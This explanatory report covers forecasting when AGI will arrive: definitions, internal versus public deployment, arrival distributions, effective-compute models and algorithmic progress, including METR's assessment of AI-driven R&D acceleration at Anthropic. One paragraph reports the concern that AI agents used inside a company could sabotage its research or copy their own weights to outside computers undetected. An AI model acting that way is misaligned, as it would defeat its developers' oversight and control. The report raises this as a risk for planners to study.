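# Preparing for the earliest plausible AGI deployment: planning under uncertainty about algorithms, compute and data

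## Arrival dates, deployment and the earliest plausible case

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the broad range of human intellectual work, unlike earlier systems, which each handled one kind of task. Companies such as OpenAI are trying to build it, but nobody knows when one of them will succeed. Informed forecasts range from 2027 to the second half of the century. Some preparations take years. For example, a government that wants its own experts to test advanced AI must first find and train them. Planners must start this work before they know when AGI will arrive, so they have to consider a range of possible dates.

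### What counts as AGI

AGI here means AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as human experts. This definition is close to OpenAI's, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but excludes physical labour and compares AI with experts rather than humans in general.

Other definitions of AGI are in use, and the arrival date depends on which one is chosen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, lists eight. One requires only that machines do most professions as well as a typical person. A stricter one requires them to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Another sets no test of ability and instead requires a change in society as large as the Industrial Revolution.

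Forecasts of AGI can vary widely with the definition used. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. For the full automation of labour, the even-odds year was 2116. Both forecasts are too old to guide anyone now, but the 69-year gap between them appeared within a single survey of one profession. Part of the gap is reasonable, since full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines. Part is probably due to wording, as Sarma and colleagues note that rephrasing a question can shift the answer by ten to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. An older snapshot of *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, on the forecasting site Metaculus, shows a smaller gap of the same kind, with a crowd median of October 2027 for "weakly general" AI and July 2032 for the more demanding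 "general" kind.

Some people think AGI is already here. The policy writer Dean Ball argued that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, was AGI. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed in January 2026, arguing that the model could not yet do things like run a vending machine profitably. Much stronger models have come out since, but the question is no easier to settle. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see the cloud clearly from the valley and sensibly pack ropes for it, but once they are inside it they cannot agree on where it began.

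Planners can work with a vague threshold for AGI as long as they tie their preparations to something specific that AI might do, such as running a cyberattack unaided or replacing a company's research staff.

### Capability, deployment and a changed society

Even with a fixed definition of AGI, its "arrival" can mean any of three events, which Sarma and colleagues distinguish. First, a system with the capability comes into existence, probably inside the company that developed it. Later, people build that capability into widely used products and workflows, which is operational deployment in RAND's sense. Later still, the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states become large enough to measure.

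Decades can pass between a technology's arrival and its widespread deployment. American factories began to install electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the manufacturing sector. AI will probably spread faster, because companies can distribute software over the internet almost instantly. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable system might also help with its own adoption. But the slow part of electrification was reorganising work around it, and the quick adoption of a chatbot is weak evidence about how quickly hospitals or ministries will reorganise their work around AGI.

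Distinguishing AGI's arrival from its deployment resolves some disagreements. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The distinction also helps planners decide which event to watch. Retraining programmes can respond to changes in the labour market, which give some warning. Security measures are needed earlier, because a dangerous capability can do harm before most people have access to it.

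Cotra's preferred milestone depends on how AI is used as well as what it can do. The milestone is a "self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems that, together with the chips, power plants and robots they depend on, could keep copying themselves if every human died. If AI could do all the necessary work but people still built and maintained the power stations, the milestone would not be met. Cotra expects any delay between capability and use within the AI industry to last a couple of years at most, because AI companies and chipmakers have strong reasons to automate their own operations quickly.

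### The first users work for the developer

Deployment here means putting a system to real use, which begins before RAND's second stage. The first people to use a new model are the staff of the company that trained it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing such internal deployment, predicts that companies will also use the most advanced future systems internally first.

According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, leading companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

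A difference of six weeks hardly matters to a preparation that takes three years, but a model kept for internal use matters much more. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2" that appeared to be stronger than its best released system. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff were using it heavily for coding, multi-step tasks and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions that it routinely trains. By November, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

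Developers can also release a model in parts. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit its strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that another option under discussion is to offer advanced systems only through business, scientific and mathematical applications.

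Public release is therefore a late sign that AGI has arrived, and it might never happen. AGI's benefits and dangers begin whether or not it is released. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, points out that AI agents working inside a company could sabotage its research or copy their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to outside computers. Tests run just before release would not catch any of this.

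Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI, needs no customers either. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks a milestone called the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI. A company could pass that point without telling anyone. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect the milestone to be reached in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development.

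Outsiders have some ways to find out, since laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI call on developers to report on the risks of internal use. But the developers may be unsure themselves. Anthropic wrote of Model 2 that its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered gains in capability, which left the company less confident in its assessment than before.

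For planning, the best definition of arrival is the first internal deployment. A company can start using a model internally soon after training it, so this is also roughly the date when the capability first exists. Public release and social change come later and need separate dates.

### Reading an arrival distribution

Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so a forecast should give an arrival distribution, which states the probability that AGI will have arrived by each of a series of dates. A percentile date is the date by which arrival has a stated probability. For example, AGI has a 10% chance of arriving by the 10th percentile date. The 50th percentile date is the median, and AGI is as likely to arrive before it as after it. The mode is the most likely year of arrival.

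These numbers can be far apart. Ord's example is a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project held earlier in 2026 for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The mode was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the middle 80% of the probability ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

The lopsided shape is typical because AGI cannot arrive earlier than now but can arrive much later if some obstacle proves hard to overcome. The distribution therefore rises to an early peak and then trails off for decades. An average is little help here because the long tail pulls it to a late year, and if the forecaster allows any chance that AGI never arrives, there is no finite average.

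Giving a single year hides nearly all of this uncertainty. People who hear "2030" tend to take it as "2029 to 2031", and to feel misled if AGI hasn't arrived by 2032. Ord divided the same forecast by American presidential terms and got 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. The next term was the most likely, but a government that planned only for that term would have had a 65% chance of being wrong.

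Single-year forecasts also change. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026. By November 2026 the group's forecasts had moved earlier again. A plan covering the whole range of dates would have avoided much of the rewriting that a plan based on the median would have needed each time.

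The distribution below is invented. It rests on no model or survey and serves only for worked examples.

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in the period | Chance that it has arrived by the end | Average chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 2029–2030 | 15% | 25% | 7.5% |
| 2031–2034 | 25% | 50% | about 6% |
| 2035–2055 | 40% | 90% | about 2% |
| After 2055, or never | 10% | – | – |

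Under this forecast, there is a 10% chance that some company will have deployed AGI by the end of 2028, a 25% chance by the end of 2030, and a 50% chance by the end of 2034. There is also a 10% chance that no company will have done so by the end of 2055. The most likely years for AGI to arrive are 2029 and 2030, but their combined probability is only 15%.

The table also shows how the forecast changes if 2030 ends without AGI. The first 25% of the probability is ruled out, so the chance of arrival in the following four years becomes 25 parts in the remaining 75, or one in three. If the 40% for 2035 to 2055 is spread evenly over those years, the new median falls in 2041, seven years later than the old one, though only four years have passed. A forecaster's median can therefore keep moving later even if they are updating correctly.

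### Readiness dates and lead times

The earliest plausible date is a low percentile date that a planner takes seriously. At the 10th percentile, the invented distribution puts it at the end of 2028. AGI is logically possible as soon as tomorrow, but using that date would not help anyone plan. The 10th percentile is a convention, and a planner with more to lose might use the 5th. Ord compares the situation to that of a mayor who learns that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The experts also find it credible that the volcano will stay quiet, but that does not justify the mayor in assuming it will.

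A target date is a planner's chosen deadline for finishing a preparation. Two planners with the same forecast can set different target dates because they face different losses from being late. The lead time is how long the preparation takes, from the decision to begin until it works. Subtracting the lead time from the target date gives the latest safe start.

Lead times are easy to underestimate because people often overlook the time a finished project takes to have an effect. Ord allows about five years for a book, which includes planning it, finding a publisher, writing it, having it printed, and then waiting a year or more for it to influence enough people to matter. Under the invented distribution, a five-year project begun at the end of 2026 would have about a 31% chance of finishing after AGI had arrived, compared with 10% for a two-year project. A three-year project due at the end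 of 2028 should have started at the end of 2025, so its planner must now find a faster version, accept a later date or drop it.

Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events are under way, when only hasty responses will be possible, so waiting for it to clear is a poor alternative. Sarma and colleagues would ask how to prepare for a range of futures instead of when AGI will arrive. For any single preparation, that means asking what should be ready, by when, and what would be lost if the date proves wrong.

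If AGI comes before the safeguards are ready, companies may deploy dangerous capabilities with nothing to contain them. If it comes decades later, early preparation may have drawn money and people away from present problems, and rules written in haste may have burdened small firms or discouraged useful research. These losses are harder to see because nobody can count the work that was never done. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejects any plan that needs more time than 2027 allows, as well as any plan that counts on the crucial events coming in 2027 and has no fallback if they come later.

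## How growth in compute, algorithms and data is turned into an arrival date

A probability distribution for AGI's arrival date can come from a survey, a betting market, a forecaster's intuition or a calculation. A calculation lets a planner see which assumptions produced the date and change the ones that look wrong. The usual method starts with compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run an AI system. Forecasters estimate how much compute would suffice for AGI, compare that with what developers have today, and work out how long it will take to close the gap.

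### The formula

Developers improve AI by using more compute and by finding better algorithms, which get the same result with less compute. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland defines effective compute as the compute used to train the leading AI system, multiplied by a factor for gains in algorithmic and data efficiency. If a company uses ten times as much compute as last year and its algorithms have become three times as efficient, its effective compute has risen thirtyfold.

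Forecasters measure this growth in powers of ten because multiplication then becomes addition. One power of ten is a tenfold increase and two are a hundredfold increase. The time to arrival is:

**years to arrival = gap ÷ (yearly growth of physical compute + yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency)**

The gap is the number of powers of ten between today's effective compute and the amount the forecaster thinks would suffice for AGI. Suppose the gap is 4, physical compute grows by 0.6 powers of ten a year (about fourfold) and algorithmic efficiency grows by 0.5 (about threefold). Effective compute then grows by 1.1 powers of ten a year, so closing the gap takes about 3.6 years. The table adds a hopeful and a discouraging case, and all its numbers are invented.

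| Case | Gap | Total growth per year | Years to arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap, fast growth | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Middle case | 4 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Large gap, slow growth | 8 | 0.6 | 13 |

The formula has no separate term for data. Better data count as a gain in efficiency, but a shortage acts as a limit, because larger training runs generally need more data and extra compute achieves less without them. If a shortage halved the contribution of physical compute from 0.6 to 0.3, the middle case would take five years. The AI Futures Project's model has no separate limit on data. The project says the model implicitly assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Lifland guesses that modelling data separately would make the dates a little later, at least where developers cannot fully rely on AI-generated data.

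### Why the late tail is long

In the table, AGI arrives 2.3 years earlier in the hopeful case than in the middle one, and almost ten years later in the discouraging case. Some of this asymmetry comes from dividing the gap by the growth rate. With the gap fixed at 4, raising growth by 0.5 brings arrival forward by about one year, while lowering it by 0.5 delays arrival by about three.

The formula also assumes constant growth, which makes its later arrival dates too early. Lifland expects investment, chip production and researcher hiring to slow within a few years unless AI has automated much work by then. The slowdown would delay the closing of a large gap, though a small one might close before it begins. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, models physical compute as growing 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then twofold, with the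 rate falling to 1.25-fold by 2058. A tenfold increase takes 2.4 years at the first rate and about ten years at the last.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Lifland's forecast for the full automation of coding is lopsided, like Kokotajlo's. Lifland's median is five years later than his 10th percentile, but his 90th percentile is more than 50 years later than his median.

Doubling the gap or halving the growth rate doubles the wait, so the more important input is the one forecasters know less about. This is usually the gap, because forecasters have records of past growth, but nobody has built AGI and measured what it takes. Across the ranges in the table, the wait ranges from 1.8 to 7.3 years when only the gap changes, and from 2.7 to 6.7 years when only the growth rate changes.

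### A threshold taken from the brain

The first forecasters to use this method, Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, set their threshold by estimating how many operations the human brain performs each second, then predicted when computers would match it. Moravec first predicted 2010, and later 2040. In about 2000, Kurzweil and Legg settled on the late 2020s, which now looks like a good guess.

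Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report (2020) instead estimated how much compute it would take to train a system like the brain. This was an improvement because a computer as fast as a brain still needs training to be useful. Cotra also forecast algorithmic progress and converted it into an equivalent increase in training compute, so the report already used effective compute. Its median forecast for AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution was 2050.

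The report is now mostly of historical interest. Compute and algorithms improved faster than Cotra assumed, and the report's compute threshold was always uncertain. Sarma and colleagues note that estimates of the brain's compute differ by orders of magnitude, and that modest changes to them can move the forecast by decades. And nobody has shown that an AI with as much compute as a brain would have general intelligence.

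Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model kept the brain-based threshold but added the effect of AI on AI research. Davidson's original settings gave an arrival date of 2040. According to AI Futures Project, newer data on compute and algorithms move that date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. A bad estimate of growth can therefore also make a forecast wrong by a decade.

### A threshold taken from task lengths

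The AI Futures Model bases its forecast on measurements of AI systems rather than on the brain. METR gives these systems software tasks and records or estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to find each system's time horizon, which is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time for a stricter measure. A system with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, however long the system itself needs.

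The modellers plot time horizons against effective compute, on a logarithmic scale, instead of against the date, so a shortage of chips would delay the arrival date they forecast. They then decide what horizon would make a system an Automated Coder, meaning that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They extend the trend to that horizon to find the effective compute required. Finally, they simulate future compute, research staff and software progress to estimate when that level will be reached, and repeat the simulation with different inputs to get a distribution of dates.

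People can disagree widely about the horizon required. In December 2025 Kokotajlo put it at three years, for 80% reliability, while AI Futures Project documents listed Lifland's estimate as 125 years. The difference is a little over five doublings, or about two and a half years of progress at the 5.5 months per doubling that both then assumed. A few months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut the requirement to one year after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. Both forecasters had also shortened their assumed doubling times, Kokotajlo to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Their dates for the Automated Coder moved about a year and a half earlier.

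The shape of the trend matters even more. If each doubling of the time horizon needs only 90% as much growth in effective compute as the one before, infinitely many doublings need only ten times as much growth as the first. If the first took five months and effective compute grew steadily, the horizon would become infinite in just over four years. At 99%, it would take almost 42 years, and at 100% it would never happen. According to METR, changing this input alone could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

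Lifland argues that the doublings must get easier, because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon. Going from 100-year to 500-year tasks should also take few new skills, whereas going from one minute to five takes many. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog objected that a software engineer spends perhaps ten years of a career writing software, so a reliable ten-year horizon would already be superhuman. On this view, the trend can stay exponential and the required horizon is lower. The project called this reasonable, and anyone can set the model up that way. For now, the choice rests largely on intuition, because short horizons are weak evidence of how the trend will behave at long ones.

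The measurements also have problems. Kokotajlo points out that more skilled people set the human times for the longer tasks, and that the curve-fitting can lower a system's horizon when it improves on some tasks. METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31, which is still few for a trend that forecasters extend to horizons of years. The horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to check than on METR's set. That difference is more than four doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at the pace the AI Futures Project was assuming.

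### Thresholds from uplift and revenue

In August 2026, AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the threshold. The group prefers coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the group tracks the excess above 1 and, in the simplest version, assumes this excess doubles at a steady rate.

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The uplift's excess over 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Evidence about the present uplift is poor. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4, but employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. A METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.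 With the other two estimates unchanged, an uplift of 4 makes the wait 13 months and an uplift of 1.04 makes it 44. That difference of two and a half years is large for a planner, but much smaller than the 21 years that depend on the shape of the time-horizon trend.

For the revenue threshold, the modellers relate the leading developer's revenue to a general index of AI capability. They then guess what the company's revenue would be when it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company sets aside for customers.

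The three thresholds gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence, but weaker than agreement between three separate forecasts, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and the same growth simulation turns each threshold into a date. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing the uplift inputs.

All three thresholds are also for automated coding, which is narrower than AGI. The model then simulates when AI will match the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, and converts research ability into general ability. Its developers describe that last conversion as very rough.

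### When AI speeds up its own progress

As AI does more of the work of improving algorithms, the growth rate of effective compute starts to depend on the level already reached. If the growth rate in the middle case doubled once half the gap had closed, arrival would take 2.7 years instead of 3.6.

The AI Futures Model and Kwa's simpler one both describe this process with the same equation, in which S is software efficiency and R is research effort:

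**yearly growth rate of S = R ÷ S^β**

More research effort speeds up growth. The exponent β (beta) sets how much harder each improvement is to find than the last, so a higher β slows growth as software gets better.

In METR's version, research effort comes from compute and human labour. If AI automates a fraction *f* of the tasks, people can spend all their time on the rest, which multiplies the labour on each remaining task by 1 ÷ (1 − *f*). That is 2 times the labour when half the tasks are automated and 100 times when 99% are. But extra labour has steeply diminishing returns. At the middle of Kwa's ranges, 100 times the labour produces only about 2.6 times the research effort if compute stays the same. The automated fraction rises with effective compute, which creates a feedback loop.

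This effect is easy to overstate. The forecasts published with the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software efficiency would keep growing twice as fast. They didn't account for improvements becoming harder to find. In the AXRP interview, Lifland imagines an AI that speeds up research a millionfold when algorithms are already close to their limit. Such an AI would transform research today, but near that limit it would achieve almost nothing because little would be left to find.

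Suppose that making software ten times as efficient multiplies research effort by 10^M, and that the next tenfold gain requires 10^β times as much accumulated research. Software progress can then keep accelerating without more chips if M is greater than β. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses a similar test, in which progress accelerates if r is above 1, and adds that progress must slow down again as software nears its limits.

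Forecasters disagree about whether AI progress would speed up or slow down as AI takes over more of the research. In the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Project model, counting only improvements in AI's research judgment, each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the last in the median case. Doublings got faster in 38% of simulations. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* found that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which favours acceleration. Hardware affects the pace in either case, and the August revision of the AI Futures Model added another delay because a company has to train a new model before it can benefit from a better algorithm.

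For planners, the feedback matters most if AGI comes early. Lifland expects especially rapid progress after an early Automated Coder, because its arrival would suggest that compute and better algorithms produce more progress than people had thought. Planners would then have less time before AGI and less time after the first clear signs of it. Kokotajlo is less sure that an earlier arrival means faster progress afterward, since companies would have far more compute to apply to whatever finally worked if it arrived late.

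### How much to trust the date

Kwa's simpler model has eight inputs, compared with 33 in the more complicated one, uses no time horizons and never lets AI automate all of AI research. Its median date for 99% automation of AI research is still in the early 2030s, and moves past 2036 only if Kwa assumes both slow automation and steeply rising difficulty. The early dates therefore do not depend entirely on the time-horizon trend.

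This is not quite an independent replication, however. Kwa started from the AI Futures Model, spent about 15 hours on the work, and took the inputs from other forecasting models and from asking around. The model also could not be tested against the past, because AI automated very little AI research before 2025.

Sarma and colleagues report that single teams or individuals produce most of the influential forecasting models, and that other researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results or look for coding errors. Forecasters and AI companies also share social networks and incentives, so several of them can make the same mistake.

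Such mistakes can move a date by years. With inputs at their median values, the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model predicted superhuman coding almost five years later than the version published that April. The group attributed about two of those years to changes in how it modeled the effect of automated research, where it had found both the conceptual error and a bug. Assuming slower growth in compute and staff added about a year, and counting the compute needed for experiments added about another. Updated estimates of other inputs added the remaining year, only part of which reflected slower progress than the group had expected.

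Another weakness is that these forecasts can leave out changes that affect several inputs at once. If investors lost confidence, AI companies would buy fewer chips, hire fewer researchers and run fewer experiments, which would slow both the growth of physical compute and progress in algorithms. Kwa's model uses the same future path of compute and staff in every simulation, so its range of dates doesn't account for such a slowdown. The latest AI Futures Project forecasts assume by design that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out deliberate slowdowns. A planner who thinks governments might slow AI down should move some probability to later dates.

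Effective compute is an imperfect measure. An algorithm is ten times as efficient only if it reaches the same capability with a tenth of the compute, and whether it does depends on the test used. A new method might greatly improve performance in mathematics without improving writing at all. The AI Futures Project now doubts that a single amount of training compute can describe how capable a system is, and its website shows a capability index by default instead.

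Sarma and colleagues rate compute trends as robust evidence about the direction of AI progress, and specific arrival dates as weak evidence. Algorithmic progress is harder to measure than physical compute. Kwa names it as one of the two main uncertainties in such forecasts, along with how much real work AI can automate at a given level of effective compute.

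## Algorithmic progress

To measure algorithmic progress, researchers fix a level of performance and compare how much compute it took to reach that level in different years. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They found that matching the accuracy of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute in 2019. The compute required had therefore halved roughly every 15 months.

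The best-known historical estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They compared hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of about five to 14 months.

If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient each year. The error range for the halving time is five to 14 months, so the yearly gain could be from 1.8-fold to more than fivefold. In the middle case from the earlier formula, AGI is four powers of ten away and physical compute grows by 0.6 powers of ten a year. AGI would then arrive in 3 to 4.7 years, depending on the halving time alone.

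The range is wide partly because nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. Researchers usually record how much models have improved, subtract what the extra training compute would have achieved alone, and credit the remainder to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth in output left over after accounting for extra labour and capital. The remainder includes everything the researchers left out, such as better data. This method also assumes that a better algorithm helps by the same factor however large the training run is.

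### Gains that need large training runs

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that this assumption is wrong. Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the inventions behind the total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, which Ho and colleagues had estimated at about 22,000-fold.

Researchers changed one component at a time in a small Transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, and measured how much compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing an older kind of network, gave a predicted improvement of 21.7-fold, but the actual combined gain was 7.9-fold. Including published estimates for the improvements they had not tested, the total was still below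 100-fold.

Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. In experiments with Transformers and LSTMs (the older networks that Transformers replaced) at a range of sizes, LSTMs needed about eight times as much compute as Transformers to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating this trend to the training runs of 2023 gives Transformers a 352-fold advantage. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data contributed another factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

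The exact figures are uncertain because the largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and leading models in 2023 had thousands of times more. Extrapolating that far turns a small error in the trend into a large one. The finding that the advantage grows with scale is better supported, since it already appears within the range tested.

Algorithms have therefore helped large developers much more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of new algorithms gave people training very small models perhaps a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to better hardware.

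It also means that compute and algorithms are not separate inputs, although the formula adds them as if they were. If a chip shortage halved both growth rates in the middle case, AGI would take more than seven years to arrive, compared with five if only physical compute slowed. Forecasts that hold the rate of algorithmic progress constant during a compute slowdown therefore probably predict AGI too early.

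### Why the estimates disagree

The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older method researchers use for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues cite a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, which are Transformers that use only part of the network for each piece of text. The efficiency advantage of these models grows by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but stays at a factor of two when compared with ordinary Transformers. A forecaster who extends the first trend could predict years of rapid progress that a developer who already uses Transformers would not see.

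The record of past models can also be misleading because newer models have tended to be larger, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of better methods from that of scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 argument by Whitfill that correcting for this might reduce Ho and colleagues' estimate about tenfold.

Researchers also disagree about the role of data. Most estimates count gains from training on better text as algorithmic progress. The usual web datasets differ in efficiency by at most about a factor of three, but the developers of one carefully filtered dataset claim a factor of ten. In September 2026, Patel and Han argued that recent progress in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, comes mostly from data. Whether gains come from data or algorithms matters for forecasting AGI's arrival only if the gains might stop, because a developer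 can run out of ways to improve its data while still having ideas for better algorithms, or the reverse.

Estimates based on pretraining also miss improvements made afterwards. Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to train "reasoning models" that work through a problem in steps. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this change was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although reasoning models cost more to run. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, reported in October 2025 that the year's large gains in mathematics and science had come largely without bigger training runs.

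The choice of test matters because reasoning helps most with problems whose answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, with reasoning models as the cause. These measures track capability by date instead of by compute, so they do not give an efficiency rate. But they suggest that, for the abilities reasoning improves, efficiency is now growing faster than the two- or threefold a year seen up to 2023.

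### Why algorithms are the hardest input to plan around

Planners may get no warning of a better training method before the improved model exists, because the method may need only new code and a training run on chips a company already has. Growth in compute is easier to anticipate, since a new chip factory takes years to build and outsiders can see a data centre going up.

Progress can also come in jumps. On a logarithmic scale, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 72% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. A single invention worth a factor of ten, as reasoning may have been, would bring AGI's arrival forward by about 11 months in the middle case. A trend line through past progress includes the average effect of such inventions but can't predict when the next one will come.

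Even a method's inventors may not recognise at first that it is a large advance. If its advantage grows with scale, it can look mediocre in a small test, and a company may have to use a lot of compute to find out how good it is. This delays some discoveries. It also means that a company with far more compute than before might find that methods it had tried and rejected now work.

A company that finds a valuable new method has good reason to keep it secret, because publishing it would help competitors. Outsiders who see only the finished model cannot easily tell whether it is better because of its algorithms, its data or its size. The strongest evidence about current algorithmic progress is therefore inside the companies.

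### How fast Anthropic is progressing

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* is the most detailed outside look at that evidence so far. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed employees and studied data on compute, training and unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

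METR relied heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased Anthropic models.

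The estimated speedup depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that other choices give speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4 times. A planner should therefore not assume that the whole industry is improving its models twice as fast as before.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. In its report, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If 80% of the extra speed comes from AI, AI alone makes progress 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast, depending on whether the total speedup is 1.9 or 2 times. Lifland and colleagues use 1.7, and moved their forecasts earlier largely because of that figure.

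METR's estimate may be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI tends to improve fastest, and because progress may have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

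Outsiders also cannot check most of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing what drives the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave governments and other planners relying on METR's judgment.

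Less information was available before METR's visit. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from other numbers in the private report. A planner would probably make different decisions if told "about 2" rather than "less than 2", though both can describe the same estimate.

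In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

The scores of the unreleased models make it much harder to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying trend had not changed. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could still argue this.

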